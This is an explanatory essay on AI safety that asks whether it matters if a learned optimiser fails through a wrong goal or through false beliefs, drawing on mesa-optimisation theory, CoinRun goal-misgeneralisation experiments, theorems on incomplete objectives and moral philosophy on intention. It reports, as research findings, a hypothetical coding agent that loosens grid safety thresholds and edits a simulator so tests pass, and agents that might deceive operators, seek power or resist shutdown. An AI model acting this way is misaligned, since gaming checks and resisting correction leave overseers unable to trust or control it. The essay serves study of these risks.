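# Does it matter for safety whether a learned optimiser fails through its goal or through its capabilities?

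## Learned optimisers and the two ways they fail

Developers of machine-learning systems choose a measure of success and a training procedure instead of writing rules for how the system should act. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until the network scores well on that measure. The result may be little more than a set of habits that happened to work, or it may be a system that searches through possible actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the best by some internal standard. AI safety researchers call the second kind a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

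A learned optimiser can do harm in two ways. In a goal failure, it competently pursues something its designers never intended. In a capability failure, it pursues the right goal but misperceives the situation, predicts badly, plans badly or carries out a sound plan poorly. The damage may look the same from outside. Researchers disagree about whether the difference should affect how they test and repair a system, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of where learned optimisers would come from.

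### Where a learned optimiser comes from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard definition of an optimiser. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal process, so good results alone do not make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it does not search through options. The optimiser is the person who searched through possible designs and chose this one.

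Training is also a search through possible settings of the network, and it keeps those that score well. So when training produces a network that plans, there are two optimisers, each with its own objective. The base objective, which developers write, is the measure by which training selects the network. The mesa-objective is whatever the network uses to choose among its options. Nobody writes it; it is whatever happened to yield good scores during training.

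Hubinger and colleagues put the relation in two lines. Training picks the parameters $\theta$ that do best on the base objective:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})]$$

The network with those parameters then picks the behaviour $\pi$ that does best on its own objective (the formula assumes a perfect planner, which no real network is):

$$\pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

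The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line. Training scores only behaviour, so two networks that behave alike on the training data get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ.

Their toy case is an agent trained in a maze where all the doors happen to be red. The base objective pays 1 for reaching a door, but in training an objective that pays 1 for reaching anything red would earn exactly the same. Suppose the agent is then tested off-distribution, that is, in situations unlike those it met in training, where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It may head for the blue door or, just as skilfully, for the red objects. They add in a footnote that it may also fail to generalise at all.

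Why should training turn out a planner in the first place, when good habits might do? For tic-tac-toe it has no reason to, since a few simple rules play the game perfectly. In harder tasks Hubinger and colleagues see a pull towards search, and part of it comes from variety. Suppose the task comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total effort $P$ to spend, counted in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of candidates. A network able to do $x$ bits of search for itself on each variant costs $f(x)$ bits to find, and the rest of the effort goes into tuning habits, spread over all the variants. Each variant then gets

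$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and training should favour the $x$ that makes this largest. An extra bit of search is worth a whole bit on every variant, while the tuning that it displaces was worth only $1/N$ as much. With invented figures: if every bit of search costs 10 bits to find, search loses out when there are fewer than 10 variants and wins when there are more. Hubinger and colleagues are frank that this is a toy model with questionable assumptions.

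Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which pushes in the same direction. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than the full list of turns for one long, complicated maze.

Some pressures in training also work against search. Search takes time when the system runs, so any penalty on slow computation favours ready-made heuristics. Training also usually proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a finished planner unless a half-built one is already useful. These considerations are all theoretical, and they show only that training could produce a learned optimiser.

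### A planner in two parts

The simplest planner that can fail in both ways has a world model, which represents the current situation and predicts what the planner's actions will cause, and an objective, which scores each possible result. To evaluate an action, the planner multiplies the probability of each result the world model allows for by that result's score, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total.

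A wrong objective in this machine produces a goal failure, while a wrong world model produces one kind of capability failure, a false belief. Capability also includes perception, prediction, the breadth of the search and the execution of the chosen plan, so a robot that sees perfectly and forecasts accurately can still drop the vase. False beliefs are the interesting case because they are easy to mistake for bad goals. When a robot acts deliberately and skilfully on a false belief, the result looks much as if it were intended, whereas a dropped vase looks like clumsiness.

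Both parts can also be wrong at once, and one error can then hide the other. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence, and whose world model wrongly implies that dirt ceases to exist when the robot removes it. The robot cleans very well, but it would stop if someone corrected its false belief.

### Both failures in one game

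CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only points come from reaching the coin, which is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In all of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

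For a capability failure, Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the picture, an illustration they used in their conference talk. The game is the same and the coin is where it always was, but the agent can no longer make sense of what is in front of it, and it blunders. (The slides put no failure rate on this.)

To produce the goal failure, Langosco and colleagues kept the visuals the same and moved the coin to a random spot within reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They suspect that this kind of failure is more dangerous because the agent keeps all its skill.

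In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that only moves right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%, because running right often leads into the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 percentage points plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Some of them worked at Aligned AI, the company that owns the remedy they were testing, but these two figures do not depend on the remedy. Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

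The agent may have been pursuing the end wall or simply moving right, since both fit its behaviour about equally well. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Its network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the learning of the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. It is therefore imprecise to speak of "the goal" of even this small network, because its two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin.

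When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. The network could evidently learn to pursue coins, but the original levels had never rewarded it for distinguishing a coin from the end of the level.

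A later finding complicates this example. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained similar CoinRun agents and examined their internal state. As far as they could tell, it did not represent the coin at all. An agent with no concept of a coin is not exactly rejecting it, so the failure could also be described as a gap in perception. It is usually called goal misgeneralisation because, after the change, the agent still has all the skills it needs to run right and can still process the image.

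### The file-deletion example

A made-up example shows the same two faults. An agent told to free disk space finds a folder. Deleting it scores 1 if a backup exists and -100 if none does. Asking the owner first scores 0. The true chance that there is no backup is 1 in 10.

An agent with a sound world model and the right objective calculates that the expected value of deletion is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. Because this is negative, it asks instead of deleting. Deletion has a positive expected value only when the chance of no backup is below 1 in 101. Three faulty agents reach a different answer.

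| Agent | Chance of no backup, as the agent has it | Score if a backup exists | Score if none does | Value of deleting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 in 10 | +1 | −100 | 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 | asks |
| A | 1 in 901 | +1 | −100 | 900/901 − 100/901 ≈ +0.89 | deletes |
| B | 1 in 10 | +1 | −1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 | deletes |
| C | any | +1 | +1 | +1 | deletes |

Agent A has the right values but a false belief, so its deletion is a capability failure. The belief might come from bad perception (it misread the backup log) or from bad inference (it read the log correctly but overlooked that the log was a year old). Agents B and C fail through their goals. B estimates the chance correctly but counts the loss of the only copy as 1 instead of 100. C does not count it as a loss at all, and would delete the folder even if it were certain that no backup existed.

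The figure of 1 in 901 was chosen so that A and B both calculate an expected gain nine times the expected loss. On the designers' scale, each of these deletions is worth −9.1 on average, whichever agent carries it out.

### Whether today's language models are optimisers

All of this assumes that the system has an internal objective, and researchers disagree about how far real systems fit that description. Even the CoinRun agent may not fit it. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that a goal failure can occur without it. A network that had only learned the habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would also have run past the coin.

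Opinion about language models varies with how much weight people give to the theoretical arguments. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats mesa-optimisation as likely in capable systems, arguing that training favours compact search procedures and that difficult tasks need planning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the weaker claim that it can happen wherever gradient descent (the standard method of training by small corrections) shapes a flexible model, including one that only learns to predict the next word. Hubinger and colleagues were more guarded in 2019. They wrote that the conditions that produce learned optimisers were very poorly understood, and that it would be hard to check whether a given network is an optimiser without a precise general definition of the term.

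Direct evidence from inside language models is recent and rather mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a demanding test for planning that a model does not write down. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must both cause the word to appear and shape the words before it. They traced the internals of five Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, continued with "an" because it already represented "accountant". When they switched that representation off, the model did worse at choosing "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". On rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

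Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* how easy it is to overread such evidence. In the largest models of three families, they could read the second line's rhyme from the network's state at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B's second line switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time at the most sensitive layer (from only five pairs of prompts, so the interval runs from 48% to 78%). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, so they were not using the rhyme information at that point, even though it was present.

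Representing a word in advance is much less than searching through options and scoring them. The closest thing to learned search that Ma and Rui cite is evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Both studies also tested only open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't cover the strongest systems of 2026. And today's agents do much of their planning in a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. An agent that lists possible actions there and picks one is searching, in a sense, but it may not pick by an objective that it represents anywhere, and the text doesn't always accurately reflect what drives the choice.

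Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found something closer to the two-part planner. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. From its internal activity they could decode a coarse map showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with both the map and the plans. This looks like a rudimentary world model, but the researchers write that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

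We can ask whether a system fails through its goal or its capabilities without first establishing that it is an optimiser in the strict sense. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the one a system appears to pursue, and they concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. A system that only behaves as if it had a goal can still appear to pursue the wrong one. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B as an agent in a grid that had a key but no door. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off the best route went towards the key. A stray goal or muddled planning could explain this, whether or not GPT-OSS-20B is strictly an optimiser.

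## The case that the distinction matters

Researchers who distinguish wrong goals from mistakes argue that, in far more capable systems and untested situations, a wrong goal can do much more damage and is also more useful for predicting what the system will do next. In a toy grid, it hardly matters whether GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key because of a stray goal or muddled planning.

### Robustness with two axes

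Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how far a system's score drops outside its training conditions. *2-D Robustness*, a short 2019 note that grew out of the work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed measuring two quantities instead. Capability is how well the system still perceives, plans and acts in the new situation, and alignment is how far it still pursues what its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent that faced altered contrast became less capable, while the agent that faced a moved coin stayed capable but became less aligned. A single score would drop in both cases without distinguishing between them.

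When capabilities and objectives can be robust separately, more robustness is not always better. Skill that carries over to a new situation helps only if the right objective carries over too. The note's author thinks that for some systems we might prefer total confusion to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. This argument applies only if the agent's skill extends to situations in which people are trying to shut it down. The CoinRun agent, for example, is good at jumping over obstacles but has no skill in resisting people.

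The author concedes that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes separately. A commenter suggested inferring from the agent's behaviour what reward it now seems to pursue, training a new system on that reward, and counting the training steps the new system needs to catch up. Langosco and colleagues used a different method, which they tested only in a small grid. They compared how probable a recorded path would be if it came from an agent heading for some square and if it came from a "device", their word for a policy that is not directed at any goal. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that kept walking to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck when its starting point changed. The first is a goal failure and the second a capability failure, so the method classified both correctly. They warn that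 it requires a prior probability for every goal the agent might have, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

### Benign and malign failures

*2-D Robustness* links its two kinds of failure to a distinction Paul Christiano had drawn earlier in *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*. He called a capability failure in a new situation benign, and the competent pursuit of an unintended goal malign.

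"Benign" is a slightly misleading word, because he thought such failures could contribute to an existential catastrophe in a high-stakes setting, much as human incompetence could. He compared them to security holes, which an attacker can exploit. But these errors have no consistent direction, whereas malign failures systematically push the world towards whatever goals AI systems tend to end up with, and so would be dangerous even without other dangerous technology.

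The distinction also helped Christiano choose which failures to target. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case, but he had some hope of ruling out malign ones, partly because training makes a network intelligent only in the parts that it exercises. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it has to use parts that were already active during training, where researchers could look for it. Benign failures can come from any part of the network that training neglected.

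Christiano admitted that the distinction is not always clear. A system might predict what a person wants and then search every possible strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction looks like an ordinary capability error, but the search turns it into strong optimisation for something the person doesn't want. Christiano hoped to make the distinction clearer by building systems that accept correction instead of acting on their best guess of our preferences, though he called this hope highly speculative.

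### The severity argument

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal failures might be more dangerous than capability failures. An agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", they write, while capability failures risk only "accidents due to incompetence". They cite a theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for the first claim, but nothing for the second.

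The theorem describes a world of several goods. A state $s$ lists how much of each good there is, and people's utility $U(s)$ rises with every good. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are physically possible, and $C$ also rises with every good. The goods therefore share limited resources, and when $C(s) = 0$, more of one means less of another. Each good has a minimum level. The robot receives an objective that rises with some of the goods and leaves out at least one. Nobody updates this objective, and the robot keeps optimising until its score approaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

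Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if this process settles, every omitted good ends at its floor. If an omitted good were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into a good that its objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Losing an omitted good entirely need not be a disaster, and their main theorem gives the condition under which it is one. Take the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ to people:

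$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually lowers people's utility to that level, provided that an omitted good has a low enough minimum. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee. The condition would typically be met because of diminishing returns.

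An invented example with one omitted good satisfies these assumptions. An agent pumps water from a river onto fields. Let $f$ be the water on the fields and $r$ the water in the river, both measured from their normal levels, with $f + r \le 0$ because the total is limited. People care about both, and each further unit of shortage hurts twice as much as the one before:

$$U = -2^{-f} - 2^{-r}$$

The agent's objective is $f$ alone. At the start the fields are dry and the river is high.

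| Water on fields ($f$, the agent's score) | Water in river ($r$) | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

At first the agent does what everyone wants. After the second row, every unit it pumps makes people worse off, and before long each one nearly doubles the loss. The final damage depends on how low the river can fall. If it cannot fall below −2, people end up exactly as well off as they began.

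Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a recommender system, follows the same curve. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they score only the first two. Utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four they score.

If the pumping agent has the right objective but a gauge that reads the river three units too high, it pumps until $f = 1.5$ and $r = -1.5$, which leaves people at about −3.2 instead of the best possible −2. A stronger pump or a lower floor would worsen the outcome under the wrong goal, but not this one. That difference is the intuition behind the severity argument, but it depends on which mistake we choose. If the gauge were stuck and always showed a full river, the agent would pump for as long as the one whose objective ignores the river. Catastrophes from false beliefs of this kind are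 the main support for the outcome view.

### How far the theorem reaches

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote about objectives that designers give a machine, and Langosco and colleagues apply the result to objectives that a machine learns in training. The mathematics doesn't depend on where the objective came from, but it requires the objective to increase with some of the things people value and be unaffected by the others. "Move right" doesn't obviously meet this requirement, because nobody valued moving right for its own sake.

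*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a related criticism by the philosopher Sven Neth. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth found the result insightful but thought it covered too narrow a range of objectives. An objective might respond to everything people care about and differ from their real values only in being simpler.

Cross and colleagues therefore studied objectives that include every good but trade them off at the wrong rate. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget it can cook a few excellent meals, many bad ones, or anything in between. For each option, some weighting of the two goods makes it the agent's favourite, including the option that sacrifices satisfaction completely. In general, a badly weighted objective can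 bring people down to a value of $\eta$ only if some efficient outcome (one where no good can increase without a loss of another) is worth $\eta$ or less to them. So even an objective with nothing missing can lead to a bad outcome, although an agent pursuing it will not waste resources.

They also prove that in a continuous world, even if training guarantees that the agent's values match people's values almost everywhere, some objective will satisfy the guarantee, however strict, and still rank the worst possible state highest. To construct one, they copy the human values, add a very thin spike at the worst state and make a few further adjustments. They say that this is not a natural objective for training to produce, and that they have shown only that such objectives exist, not that they are likely. They expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The severity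 argument likewise establishes how bad a wrong goal could be, but not how often one would be that bad.

A newer theorem, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), comes closest to the claim that confusion may be preferable. It gives conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe in pursuit of virtually any objective that scores outcomes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there. The paper's more practical case is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be safer because it would struggle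 to get even one change accepted.

Their argument runs through the amount of information that a safe objective has to contain. If $r^{*}$ is what people really want and $\hat{r}$ is the objective the agent receives, safety requires

$$I(r^{*};\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits that the objective carries about people's wishes. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. When $p_{\text{att}}$ is tiny, the objective has to cover a huge number of fallback outcomes. The other factor measures the gap between the safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$ and the value people would get from an agent that optimised something unrelated to their wishes. That value has average $\overline{V}$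 and spread $\overline{\sigma}$.

Marklund and colleagues think the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but it is very sensitive to inputs that nobody has measured. With invented inputs (a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the unrelated objective and an attainability of one in a billion), the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not obviously out of reach. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the number stays large, but the groups must still be independent of one another, and human preferences are probably much more regular than that.

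A more basic problem with using this theorem to compare goals with beliefs is that its safe, incompetent agent knows nothing about the world. The theorem therefore supports preferring a totally confused system to a competent one with the wrong objective. It doesn't show that a false belief does little harm, because an agent may know nearly everything and be wrong on one point that matters.

All these results depend heavily on strong optimisation and shared resources. If the irrigation agent's pump could move only two units of water, the agent would stop at the best row of the table, even with the wrong goal. If the fields drew on a separate rain tank, the river would lose nothing. Marklund and colleagues themselves prove that, for any amount of information about people's wishes, there is an objective that leaves people better off than an uninformed agent would, as long as the agent pursues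 it weakly enough. They add that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign.

Langosco and colleagues report a fairly harmless case. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key, and trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Mostly this slowed it down. Occasionally it got distracted by the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to pick those up.

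*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two reference points for grading such cases. The upper one is the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The lower one is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which typically means that everything people have built is gone. A robot that knocks over a vase lands just below the upper point, while a catastrophe lies a long way towards the lower one. An agent that wanted to hurt people could produce an outcome below the lower point, but the people who worry about wrong goals mostly aren't worried about malice. They compare the danger to clearing a rainforest, which is a disaster for the animals although nobody wishes them harm.

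However, a goal that is only slightly wrong can still be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model in which an agent can either stay at an instrumental goal, which is valuable only as a means to the final goal, or go on to the final goal. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. The agent with the keys confused means and ends in a similar way but lost little by it. The damage from this confusion depends on the environment at least as much as on the size of the error.

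### The forecasting argument

The other reason to distinguish the failures is that doing so helps predict what an agent will do, as the file-deleting agents from earlier show. Once someone corrects Agent A's false belief about the backup, it behaves like the sound agent. Agent B, which gives too little weight to the loss of the only copy, deletes whenever the chance that no backup exists is below 1 in 2, and better information doesn't change that. If B gives equally little weight to other people's losses elsewhere, we should expect trouble with their emails and databases too. A's mistake should recur only where something misleads it in the same way.

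The two agents also have different reasons to accept correction. A has the goal its designers intended, so a better estimate helps it achieve that goal. B would score worse by its present standard if someone changed that standard, so it has a reason to prevent the change if it can foresee it. Langosco and colleagues warn that systems that competently pursue a misaligned goal may seek power and deceive their operators for instrumental reasons, and that a highly advanced one might keep its operators from shutting it down. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says the failure he most wants to avoid is egregious misalignment, a term he uses for an AI that strategically deceives him and resists his attempts to correct it.

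Resistance would also rule out the main way to avoid the outcome the severity theorem describes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can use an incomplete objective safely if they keep revising it. The objective has to cover the goods that matter most at that moment, and the robot has to work without waste and slowly enough for people to react. In the irrigation example, water on the fields is the right objective until both levels are back to normal, and then someone should switch off the pump. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this works only if the robot does not hinder people from changing its objective.

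A commenter on *2-D Robustness* argued that diagnosing the type of failure should guide research, since capability failures might disappear with scale while alignment failures get worse.

The forecast's value depends on knowing which wrong goal the agent has. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in its way. The agent had evidently learned the colour more than the shape, although the reward favoured neither. Someone who knew only that it might have picked up a wrong goal could not have predicted which object it would choose.

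The prediction that an agent will resist depends on even more conditions. The agent must understand that people may intervene, plan far enough ahead for this to matter, and care enough about its goal to act on it. A narrow goal pursued for only one game does little to meet them. Mistakes can also recur across tasks, since an agent that trusts old records too much will do so with every folder it meets. An agent with exactly the right goal may still fight its operator if it mistakes the person at the switch for an intruder.

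## The case that only outcomes matter

A robot may break its operator's arm because it mistakes him for an intruder, or because he is in the way of a goal nobody meant it to have. The injury is the same in both cases. The outcome view holds that a system's safety depends only on what it causes, so it makes no difference in itself whether an accident came from a false belief or a wrong goal.

Moral philosophers have defended views of this sort for more than two centuries, mostly with people in mind. The view also has a practical version. Engineers, regulators and courts that deal with accidents often start with the damage and only later, if at all, ask what happened inside whatever caused it.

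### Motives and acts

Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on the general happiness. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill thought that someone who saves another person from drowning does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. The motive affects our opinion of the rescuer, but not whether the rescue was right.

J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out in order to torture him, and Davies asked whether that rescue is morally right. Mill replied that Davies had confused intention, which is what a person wills to do, with motive, the feeling that makes him will it. The morality of an action, Mill said, depends entirely on the intention. The tyrant's rescue is only the first step of something far more atrocious, so his act differs from an ordinary rescuer's.

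So Mill supports the outcome view less than he first appears to. He sets aside the feeling behind a plan but still counts the plan itself, and a learned optimiser's objective belongs at least partly with the plan. Suppose one agent deletes a log file because it thinks the file is clutter, and another deletes it to hide a break-in that it is going to repeat. On Mill's account, the two agents have done different things. Someone who counts only outcomes can agree that the cover-up is more worrying, but only because another break-in will follow.

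The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the outcome view more support. *intention and impermissibility* (2007), a blog post about his work, describes his test, in which you take an act that seems wrong because of a bad intention, replace the intention with negligence, and see whether the act becomes acceptable. If you have good grounds for thinking that your neighbour is trying to kill his wife, you shouldn't buy him poison, even if you are too absent-minded to make the connection. Replacing the intention with negligence swaps a bad goal for something very like a false belief, and the wife is in just as much danger.

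Scanlon and Dancy, in *Intention and Permissibility*, discuss whether an agent's intentions can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. In his half, Scanlon imagines a commander who describes a planned raid to the Prime Minister and asks whether it is morally permissible. The raid would destroy a munitions plant, kill a certain number of civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. Scanlon thinks it would be very odd for the Prime Minister to reply that the answer depends on whether the commander would intend the deaths or merely foresee them.

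However, courts do take intention seriously. *Reconsidering Double Effect* (2016) compares two generals who order the same bombing. General A orders it even though civilians are likely to die, and General B orders it because they are. If their diaries revealed these reasons, a court applying the existing law of war would acquit A and hold B accountable for a war crime. Scanlon considers this a mistake, since the action and its result are the same.

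Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, sets out Scanlon's explanation of why so many people side with the courts, which is that they confuse two questions. The deliberative question is whether I may do something, and the critical question is whether a person took the right things into account, in the right way, when deciding. If I break a promise for selfish reasons, my selfishness is a fault in how I decided, but the act is normally wrong just because I had promised.

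Applied to AI, this explanation counts against the view that only outcomes matter. Developers who investigate an accident already know that the agent should have left the folder alone. They have to decide whether to keep using the agent, so they need to know how it makes decisions, which is the critical question. Scanlon's argument shows that intention is mostly irrelevant to judging an act, but he says himself that it is still relevant to judging the agent.

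Lillehammer doubts that intention is irrelevant even to acts. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in the first round. It is true, and they would have heard it eventually, but I say it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks my intention is part of what makes this act a humiliation, and that its being a humiliation fully explains why it was wrong. Lying may be the closest equivalent for a machine. An agent that reports a backup where there is none has lied only if it internally represents the report as false and makes it in order to mislead. The user who trusts the report loses the same files whether it was a lie or an error. If Lillehammer is right, the lie may be the worse act, but someone concerned only with safety can accept that and still care only about the lost files.

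### Actual and expected outcomes

"Only outcomes matter" can refer to the outcomes that occur or to those someone should expect. Frank Jackson published the standard example of the difference in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through it. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which.

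The Encyclopedia gives a perfect cure a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-100) = 0$$

while A has an expected value of 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows for certain that one of the other two drugs would do better. If she prescribed B and it happened to be the cure, the patient would have the best possible outcome, and we would still blame her.

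The actual outcome is a poor standard for decisions. According to Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, Jackson objects that people can only be guided by something they are in some way aware of when they choose. He proposes that the agent should maximise expected value, using the agent's actual beliefs for the probabilities and the correct ranking of outcomes for the values.

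This recipe separates beliefs from goals, a separation that is pointless on the outcome view. In the file-deletion example, Agent A was too sure of the backup, but by Jackson's standard it made the decision it ought to have made, because deletion maximised expected value given its beliefs. Agent B did not, because it undervalued the only copy.

The Encyclopedia distinguishes this belief-relative standard from an evidence-relative one, which takes the probabilities from the agent's evidence. Under the evidence-relative standard, whether A decided correctly depends on where its false belief came from. A decided wrongly if it overlooked the date on a year-old log, because its evidence didn't support its confidence, but correctly if somebody had forged a convincing log.

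Anyone who holds the outcome view must therefore choose carefully whose probabilities to use. The Encyclopedia mentions in passing that one might sometimes use the evaluator's beliefs or evidence, and the outcome view seems to need this. By the developers' probabilities, deletion has a bad expected outcome whichever agent does it, so they can judge it bad without waiting for a file to disappear or excusing A for its sincere mistake.

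Heydari Fard raises a further difficulty for Jackson, whose view was attractive partly because it would stop blame from depending on luck. She points to studies in which outside factors strongly influence what people want, so someone can also have the wrong desires through bad luck. A trained network is an extreme case, since training shaped both its objective and its world model and it controlled neither. We therefore can't justify treating Agent A differently from Agent B on the grounds that A's fault was an accident and B's was not.

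### Goals and beliefs as things with effects

Some consequentialists apply their standard to more than acts. Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that motives are good or bad only because of their effects. Derek Parfit extended the claim to desires, dispositions, beliefs, emotions, the colour of our eyes and the climate, and Shelly Kagan added atoms and sewer systems. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith named the position global consequentialism. They defined the right thing of any kind, whether an act, a rule or a set of motives, as the one with more value than the available alternatives.

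Ord noticed that the formula is incomplete. We can't evaluate a tropical climate, for instance, without knowing whether it is the climate of Oxford, of England or of the whole world. He therefore evaluates things in a role, which is a sentence with a blank in it, such as "Oxford had a ___ climate in the eighteenth century". He fills in the blank and asks how good the world would be if the sentence were true. The role can matter a good deal, because the best motives for Jane to have may not be the best ones for her to aspire to.

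For a learned optimiser, two of these sentences are "this agent has the objective ___" and "this agent has the world model ___". We evaluate each by holding the rest of the agent fixed and asking what would happen. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that cleans well only because it falsely believes that removed dirt ceases to exist. Given its objective, it is better for the robot to have this false belief than a true one.

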